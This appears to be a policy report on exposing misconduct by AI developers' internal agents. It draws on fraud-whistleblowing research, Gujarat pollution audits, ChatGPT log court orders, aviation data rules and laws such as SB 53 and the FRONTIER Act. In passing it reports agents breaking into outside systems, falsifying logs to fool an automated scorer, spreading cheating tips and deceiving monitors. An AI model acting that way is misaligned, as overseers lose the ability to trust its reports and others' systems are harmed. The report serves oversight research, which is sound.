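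The economists read about 800 news articles on each case to find whose actions first led to the fraud's exposure, since that is not always the person the public remembers. They credit a Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. They credit journalists only if the story doesn't attribute its information to any source, even an anonymous one. By that rule, none of the 14 AI break-ins would count as a journalist's discovery.

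The companies themselves revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 came to light as follows.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
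| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with an official duty to look for fraud, together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Journalists count for much more in the weighted column because exposing a scandal at a famous company helps a reporter's career more than exposing one at a lesser-known company.

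Employees and auditors exposed 42 of the 152 cases (28%) and were the only groups that got most of their information from inside the company. People who relied mainly on public information or on what regulators could demand exposed the rest, and a developer's internal use of its agents generates very little of either. Short sellers also need shares to bet against and a share price that would fall if the truth came out. An agent's misconduct in a test would have to be very serious to move the share price of a company the size of Google.

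### What exposing a fraud costs and pays

Dyck and colleagues compared the groups statistically and found that those who could expect a financial reward were 23 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud, and those who could advance their careers were 11.5 points more likely. A lack of inside access lowered the chance by 15 points, but this effect was not statistically significant when the economists weighted the frauds by size.

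Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility as a result. Many others hid their identity (the manuscript gives 45% in one place and 37% in another). These figures probably understate the usual harm from speaking out, because people who expected the worst would have kept quiet and so don't appear in the study. The insiders who told reporters about Meta's break-in and OpenAI's German wiki also stayed anonymous.

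Employees were more likely to expose fraud when they could earn money by doing so. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of frauds in other industries. Two of the whistleblowers received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million.

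The economists checked whether rewards attracted false accusations, and found that weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. The healthcare difference also remained after they allowed for the possibilities that employees in regulated industries might be more conscientious and that companies with fewer layers of management might let more people see what executives do. The main weakness is the small number of cases. The published percentages imply that employees exposed seven of 17 healthcare frauds and 19 of the other 135. If somebody else had exposed two of those seven first, the healthcare share would have been 29%.

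A reward for reporting AI failures would need a different design from the False Claims Act's, which pays 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. An agent that fills a wiki with cheating tips has usually taken no money from the government. A share of a fine might be too little. The same percentages of a hypothetical $1 million fine would give an employee $150,000 to $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career at a leading developer. An employee can also provoke an agent into misbehaving, as OpenAI's staff did to test its monitor, but would find it hard to stage an accounting fraud alone. Rewarding evidence that a company had concealed a serious failure would therefore be safer than rewarding evidence that an agent had misbehaved.

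Auditors had little incentive to expose a client's fraud. Half of the 16 who did lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud another outsider exposed. Exposing a fraud didn't significantly help auditors win new clients either. Journalists who exposed fraud did better. Of the 17 the study followed, three (18%) had a better job a year later and none had a worse one, while 10% of their colleagues in similar posts had moved up and 12% had moved down.

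In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors. It also stopped auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audited. Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that came to light before the act and 24% of those that came to light after it. This fits the idea that auditors speak more freely when managers can't dismiss them, but the same period brought new auditing standards and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which frightened other auditors. The economists could not separate these causes.

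The same act strengthened legal protection for employees who report fraud, yet the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. Most of that fall occurred because auditors exposed a larger share, which left less for everyone else. Among the frauds that auditors did not expose, employees' share fell only from about 19% to 17%. Still, there is no sign that protection alone brought more employees forward, and there is stronger evidence that rewards do.

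### Frauds that nobody exposed

The study covers only frauds that became public, so it can't show how often employees who know about a fraud report it, or how many frauds companies quietly stop early.

In a later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients faced much closer scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to come to light. The economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year.

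If that rate applied to the earlier sample, the 216 exposed frauds would be among about 650 in total, and employees would have exposed 4% of that total. Yet the economists think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, which would mean that employees commonly knew about frauds but rarely disclosed them.

The one-third figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because listed companies must publish audited accounts and AI developers publish nothing as detailed about their internal agents. But the method has a rough parallel in AI. OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic to search its old test logs, where it found break-ins it had missed. The parallel is incomplete because Anthropic did the searching itself.

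### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. An audit team was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports.

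In practice, a plant could look for an auditor who would give it a favourable report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped at least some of the measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly used them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

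- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

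Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that were under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false pollution readings. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at 75% to 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

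Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. For example, an auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work.

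About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrank the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which the regulator treated most harshly. When it took action against a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over. Better audits seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where a true report could bring a severe penalty.

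Duflo and colleagues caution that the results come from one industry setting and two years, and that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Which parts apply to AI

| | Old Gujarat system | Experiment | AI evaluations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Sometimes the developer |
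| Can the client drop the auditor? | Yes | No | Usually |
| Independent re-checks | Almost none | 20% of readings | None as a routine |
| What counts as a pass | A numerical limit | The same limit | Mostly the evaluator's judgement |

The closest parallel is the choice of evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, lists "methodological independence" among the things outside assessors can offer. An independent method did little good in Gujarat, where a plant could pick a different auditor the next year. The auditors were supposed to use the same equipment and procedures as the colleges that re-checked them, but their reports were still false.

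The short time that AI evaluators get is similar to the low price of an audit in Gujarat, because both can limit how much gets checked. An evaluator with too little time to do the tests properly can't give much assurance, even if its report is honest. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra, though that doesn't suggest any dishonesty.

The comparison with auditors is weaker on payment. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but METR refuses payment for its risk assessments. AVERI, an auditing institute that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January, accepts free use of developers' models but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). A central fund would do little for evaluators like these, because they depend on developers for access rather than money. The assignment of auditors in the Gujarat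 reform would be more useful to them, but it would have to come with a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report. AI evaluators also publish under their own names and have reputations to lose. OpenAI named METR as an assessor again after METR's unflattering August report, so evaluators don't always lose access after criticizing a developer.

Re-checking is much harder to do for AI agents. A factory that emits too much in March will probably still be doing so ten days later, so a college can take its own sample. An agent's log describes a single run, and normally only the developer has it. A second evaluator could read the same log and catch the first one's mistakes, but both would be misled if the agent had falsified entries, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack. Rerunning the model may not reproduce what happened. If an agent reaches someone else's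 systems, the victim's records provide a partial second copy, but there may be no second copy if the agent stays inside the company.

Paying for accuracy is also difficult without a second measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever commissions an inspection changes the conditions at random and checks whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, an outside body could insert invented misconduct into some of the logs an evaluator reviews and base part of the evaluator's fee on how much of it they find. This would test the evaluator's diligence, but not whether the developer had handed over every log.

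*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would give auditors secure access to non-public information and cover internal deployment as well as public products. It also recommends accrediting AI auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Sarbanes-Oxley set up to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) raises another obstacle, finding enough qualified people. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, and any certified team could measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators are less interchangeable. For example, Goodfire, which studies the inside of models, couldn't simply take over Apollo's assignment at OpenAI. For some questions, only two or three organisations may be qualified, and conflicts of interest could exclude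 one of them. But assigning evaluators is useful even with two candidates, because neither gains work by being lenient if the developer doesn't choose between them.

Even a good system for assigning auditors reaches only the companies that take part. In Gujarat, around 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could legally close them for this. Some had shut down or no longer qualified, but the researchers found signs that, among plants under the old rules, especially dirty ones were avoiding audits. AI developers can refuse an evaluation more easily, because most current arrangements are voluntary.

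## Privacy of the people in the logs: the ChatGPT court order and airline flight data

A developer that refuses to show its agents' logs to outsiders will usually cite trade secrets, but it could also cite the privacy of its staff. An internal log records the employee's work as well as the agent's. It can contain abandoned drafts, mistakes, complaints about a manager and basic questions the employee would not have asked a colleague. If the agent has access to email or chat, the log may also include messages from people who never used the agent, including details of their pay or health.

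The staff-privacy objection is that outside review could expose this material, give managers new grounds for discipline, and push employees towards tools that keep no log. If employees switched, the review would also become less useful, because they would probably move their most awkward sessions first.

Few people seem to have made this objection about AI developers. OpenAI came closest when it defended its own monitor's design by citing employees' privacy, but it was not turning outsiders away. The employees who were afraid after the OpenAI dismissals feared punishment for talking to evaluators. Any developer could still raise the objection, so it is worth testing.

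Self-monitoring already exposes employees to the people who can discipline them. OpenAI's monitor checked almost every internal coding session, partly to find breaches of the company's security rules. An outside reviewer such as METR cannot fire employees, so staff who would avoid logged tools because of outside review already have a stronger reason to avoid them. Outside review adds some exposure, particularly in a field so small that the reviewer may be a future colleague.

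The privacy objection is also weakest for some of the most important logs. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during training or cybersecurity tests, where software typically gives the agents their tasks. Those logs should contain relatively little that employees wrote, though they may contain victims' passwords or files. A developer worried about its staff's privacy could open its training and evaluation logs first.

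### What European law requires of employers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring staff. Consent rarely provides one because employees can't easily refuse, so most employers rely on a "legitimate interest" such as security, which they have to weigh against employees' rights. They must also tell staff what data they collect and why, collect no more than they need, and delete it when they no longer need it. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the employer must assess that risk in writing beforehand. Countries can add their own workplace rules. In Germany, for example, an elected works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

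Telling staff in general terms that they are monitored may not be enough. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer. His employer had dismissed him after recording private messages he sent from a work account. Company rules banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages.

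The GDPR doesn't forbid a developer from passing staff logs to an evaluator, but the developer would need a legal basis for that as well, and would have to tell the staff. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The company holding the key that links the codes to names must still treat the data as personal. A developer with European staff therefore has a legal reason, as well as an ethical one, to keep that key from evaluators.

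### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The fullest argument so far about privacy and AI logs arose from a lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. In May 2024 the Times and other news organisations asked for ChatGPT logs related to their work. OpenAI compresses old conversations and would have had to decompress billions of them to search them all, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), these were randomly selected from December 2022 to November 2024 and included none from business customers.

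In October 2025 the parties disagreed over whether the news organisations would receive the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search it for passages from their work and hand over the conversations it found. For the rest, it would supply software-assigned labels showing how people were using ChatGPT. The news organisations' estimates implied that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) had a specific connection with their work.

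In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification would not adequately protect these people. Its process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove private information that didn't identify anyone directly, such as medical details or confidential source code. Even without names, people can sometimes work out who wrote something. In 2006 AOL released searches by 650,000 anonymised users, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI also said that its users had no chance to object.

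This argument applies at least as strongly to employees, since a colleague may recognise them from a project or a turn of phrase. OpenAI described the same process more favourably to its users, telling them that it also removed passwords and other sensitive information. Both descriptions can be true, but anyone who read only one would be misled about how much privacy remained.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why its de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricted the use of evidence in the case, were not enough to protect users' privacy. In December she refused to reconsider. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the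 de-identification and the protective order. She also found that conversations without copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people ordinarily used ChatGPT.

On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 case in which an appeals court said that a judge should have limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls to relevant ones. Stein thought the privacy interests here were weaker because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* quotes a passage in which he added that she did not have to explain explicitly why she had rejected OpenAI's search proposal.

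Stein reviewed Wang's rulings for clear error rather than deciding the matter afresh. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". The balance she struck was therefore permissible, though another judge might have struck a different one. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged, Confirmed* (2026) reports that another ruling from the same court soon cited his reasoning on the weak privacy interests of people who use AI services.

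The point about voluntary disclosure carries less weight for employees. A person who dislikes OpenAI's privacy policy can stop using ChatGPT, but an engineer whose employer expects everyone to work with agents would have to find another job. The engineer's log, however, records work on the company's own systems, while a ChatGPT conversation may be about something as private as a divorce.

### After the order

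OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company used access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing data that was not directly relevant. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the news organisations then alleged that OpenAI had deleted or replaced millions of the logs selected for the sample and had changed the conversations' identifiers. They also said that it had made billions of redactions (two billion would average 100 per conversation), which hid the names of news outlets and journalists and made the logs hard to search.

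These are one side's allegations, but the danger they identify is real. An automated tool that removes people's names will also remove a reporter's byline, and in this case the byline could show whose article ChatGPT had copied.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a further 88 million anonymised conversations, which OpenAI had only recently found (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). The two sides were to discuss privacy protections for them later that week. The conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The same order required OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal. A developer therefore can't promise its staff that outsiders will never read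 their notes, whether or not it lets evaluators in.

In July the plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the original 20 million conversations. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of violating court orders and failing to preserve logs.

OpenAI's rejected search proposal would be a poor way to review agents. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. METR and Redwood had this problem with the first transcripts OpenAI gave them. An agent's misconduct is also harder to search for than a copied article, whose sentences are already known, because it may take a form that nobody has thought to look for.

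### When the Times protected its own employees' logs

Another dispute in the same lawsuit is a closer parallel with the workplace. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal tool that Times employees use to work with OpenAI's models. The Times resisted, partly because some entries might reveal journalists' sources or legal advice. Magistrate Judge Wang's *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025) denied the request in September.

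OpenAI later complained that the court had protected the Times' private information but not that of innocent ChatGPT users. The contrast looks unfair, but Wang had found the Times employees' logs irrelevant because the case was about what OpenAI had done with Times articles, not what the employees did with OpenAI's models. She had not ruled that their privacy outweighed the need for evidence. An evaluator investigating an agent would have no difficulty showing that the agent's log is relevant, since it is the most relevant evidence available.

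Wang also thought the cost would be out of proportion, because checking more than 80,000 entries for legally protected material, at one minute each, would take about 1,333 hours and cost around $1 million. A developer could make a similar complaint, since checking ten million agent runs at the same speed would take about 167,000 hours. The developer can't have people check everything before an evaluator arrives, so it has to screen the logs automatically, or let the evaluator read them unscreened and restrict how the logs are used afterwards.

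### How American airlines monitor their pilots

Airlines have had to solve a similar problem, because they want to learn from pilots' small mistakes before one causes a crash. Many American airlines run a voluntary programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Equipment on the aircraft records data such as speed, altitude and engine settings on ordinary flights. Software then flags moments when a flight went outside chosen limits, such as by descending too fast near the runway.

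The airline's analysts can study such an event without knowing who was flying. In 2004 guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' association, who can link the data to a particular flight or crew. If the analysts need to know why a crew descended so fast, the gatekeeper can ask the pilots and report the answer without naming them.

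Section 13.401 of the FAA's regulations also bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule binds only the FAA, so pilots depend on agreements with their airlines for protection from discipline at work. The airline must give the FAA aggregate data, meaning statistics drawn from many flights. Since 2007 airlines have also been able to pool de-identified data in a national programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. An airline can learn from the pooled data that others have trouble with the same airport approach, which it could not discover from its own flights.

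Flight data are mostly numbers, so they reveal little about a pilot once the name is removed. Because an agent's log is mostly text, some of it in the employee's own words, it is more like a cockpit recording, for which Congress made separate rules.

After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) brings together a small group to listen to the cockpit recording and prepare a transcript. The group can include people from the airline, the pilots' union and the aircraft's manufacturer. Federal law forbids the NTSB from publicly releasing the recording, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It must do so at its public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when it publishes most of its other factual reports. A court can let the parties to a lawsuit hear the recording under restrictions if the transcript isn't enough for a fair trial.

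The investigators therefore hear everything, but the public reads only what is relevant to the accident, as judged by the NTSB rather than the airline. An AI developer that copied the rule would let evaluators read complete logs and choose which extracts to publish, as long as they published no personal material. METR and Redwood had nothing like this freedom in August. Staff privacy also could not have justified OpenAI's limit of thirty extracts, because the limit applied to the agents' reasoning, and the evaluators could have removed the name of any employee mentioned there.

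Short retention also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone secured it. Congress has since required airliners to adopt recorders that keep 25 hours. Agent logs may need to last much longer. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, its search in July would have missed the break-in from April.

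### What redaction can hide

Names are fairly easy to remove from an agent's log, and an investigator seldom needs them at first, but removing the surrounding detail can change who appears to be responsible.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free some storage space and says a colleague has agreed that the March folder can be deleted. The agent deletes the colleague's April folder instead. The table shows how the log of this incident would look after different redactions.

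| What the developer removes | What the reviewer would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent deleted the wrong folder |
| Names, with a consistent label for each person | The agent deleted the wrong folder |
| Names and folder names | The agent did as the employee asked |
| All of the employee's messages | The agent deleted a folder without being asked |

Replacing folder names with "folder 1" and "folder 2" would still let a reviewer distinguish the folder the colleague had released from the one the agent deleted. The same method works for people, but the labels should also show their roles. A reviewer who can't tell a tester from an ordinary user may mistake a deliberate provocation for a real failure. Each person's label must also stay the same across logs, so that a reviewer can tell whether one person approved 30 dangerous requests or 30 people approved one each.

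Detailed labels make people easier to identify. If only one member of the security team worked on a certain Sunday, "security engineer, Sunday night" identifies that person to anyone who knows the rota. An outside evaluator may not know it, but managers do, and they can also look up the original log. De-identification therefore gives employees some protection from outsiders but little from their employer.

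Sampling has a similar weakness. In the ChatGPT case, Wang counted the smaller number of logs as a safeguard, and it did leave out most users. But a developer has far fewer employees than ChatGPT has users. If 5,000 employees used agents equally often, a random sample of 3,000 runs would include at least one run from about 45% of them, even if the sample were a tiny share of all runs.

### A gatekeeper for agent logs

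A developer could have someone the staff trust, such as an elected representative or an outside lawyer, hold the key that links labels to employees. An evaluator who wanted to know whether an employee had noticed a warning would ask through this person. The employee could then admit to clicking "approve" without reading the request, and the developer would learn that its approval screen wasn't working.

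Working through a go-between would take the evaluator longer and make interviews less valuable, because the go-between may not notice an evasive answer or know which technical point to pursue. Delay would hardly matter in a review of last month's logs, but it could be disastrous during an attack, so the company's emergency staff would still need to know immediately whose session was involved. The go-between could also be too protective. To reduce that risk, the evaluator should be able to report publicly how many questions went unanswered, and employees willing to speak directly should be free to do so.

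Limits on punishment would hinder an investigator very little and might bring in more evidence. As in aviation, the protection should not cover deliberate misconduct, such as telling an agent to disable its monitor. It would also have to apply to the developer's own use of the logs. Otherwise, managers could punish an employee for a mistake that the company's monitor had flagged, even if the evaluator's copy of the same log could not be used for punishment.

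The airline rule should not be copied in full, however, because it protects the airline as well as the pilot. An AI developer with the same protection could submit the log of a serious break-in to the programme and then argue that a regulator may not use it. Protecting employees but not the company would avoid this, but it would make a voluntary scheme less attractive to developers, since airlines have joined theirs partly because of the protection.

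Aggregate figures are the least intrusive data a developer can share. Monthly counts of unauthorised deletions would let outsiders follow trends and compare developers, provided everyone counted in the same way. The counts could not show why an agent deleted a particular folder, and outsiders would have to rely on the developer's own counting.

### Summaries that spare reviewers the raw text

An AI model could read the raw logs and give evaluators only a description of each. OpenAI did something similar for a study of how people use ChatGPT. It de-identified a million messages and had software classify them, and no one on the research team was allowed to see the text. This method works well for questions such as how many people ask for help with writing, where a few wrong labels hardly affect the result.

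Summaries are riskier when the question is whether an agent misbehaved. METR and Redwood saw leniency towards agents in GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, and a summary written to protect staff could also mislead by omitting what an employee told the agent. If an employee told an agent to finish a job "whatever it takes", the summary might include only the request to finish the job. The agent would then seem to have broken the rules without any encouragement.

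Evaluators can check the summaries against a small random sample of the original logs. If 5% of the summaries were seriously wrong, a sample of 60 logs would probably reveal the problem. It would still miss some mistakes, so evaluators also need the original text of any run that looks serious. In most of these runs, the employee's exact instruction and the agent's next few steps should show whether the employee or the agent caused the act, so the rest of the employee's activity that day can stay private.

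## What governments can demand to see

An AI developer can refuse an evaluator, but it cannot lawfully ignore a valid government order. In December 2026, though, most of what American officials could require developers to disclose about internal AI use was brief and written by the developers themselves. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and the White House accord is voluntary. A few states and the European Union have acted before the federal government.

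### Summaries of internal risk

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law's strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

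*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

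Officials therefore read a summary of a risk assessment, and the law gives them no routine way to see the assessment or the evidence behind it. A developer can face a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but officials would first need a reason to doubt the statement. The public sees even less because, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

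New York's RAISE Act also requires quarterly summaries, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It adds a register of large developers, who must renew their registration every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that officials will learn from the register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run internally.

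Three months is a long gap between summaries in this industry. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If summaries are due every 13 weeks and a model's six weeks of internal use begin at a random time, the chance that a due date falls within them is 6 in 13, or about 46%. More than half the time, officials would learn of the internal use only after the public knew about the model.

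Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, a developer gives regulators a full report on a model's abilities and test results when it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes.

### Incident reports

The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting one. It covers four things:

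- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

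Three of the four categories require harm. According to the legislature's analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause it. It is therefore doubtful that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Some agents falsified their logs, but mostly to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

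The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small would hardly persuade a company to report an incident it expects to be expensive once it becomes known.

California's emergency office must limit access to internal-use reports to staff who need them, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish yearly figures without the companies' names. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the reports from developers.

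Europe's code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can include a model copying its own weights out of the company. Kwon and Casper note that the reporting duty covers a model's whole life, so it applies even if the developer never releases the model. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the AI Act itself requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

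The broadest reporting duty is in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whereas SB 53 requires that it cause death or injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. That period could have started in May, when a team at OpenAI saw early signs of misconduct, even though its leaders had not grasped what the signs meant. Each day of delay would be a separate violation, so hiding an incident for 100 days past the deadline could cost up to $100 million.

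But the bill doesn't define "loss of control." The phrase could cover both an agent that ignores one instruction and an agent that evades a shutdown, and developers would probably read it narrowly until a regulator or court told them otherwise.

### Audits

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. A State Assembly committee had added an audit requirement to an earlier version, starting in 2030 to give the new field of AI auditing time to grow. Illinois has since required audits from 2028 through SB 315.

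The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, including for internal use, and report at least every six months.

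Both kinds of auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. The evaluators at OpenAI had to negotiate for that access. Licensed verifiers would have to describe any material limit on their access. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so officials would not have to wait for the company's redactions.

The bill gets some things right when judged against the Gujarat experiment. It bans pay that depends on the result, and it bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it has a reason to report bad news. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, which was one of the main faults of the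 old system in Gujarat. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while running a joint business with it.

### The logs themselves

No American AI law in force gives officials routine access to agents' logs. Officials can still get logs in other ways, usually after something has gone wrong.

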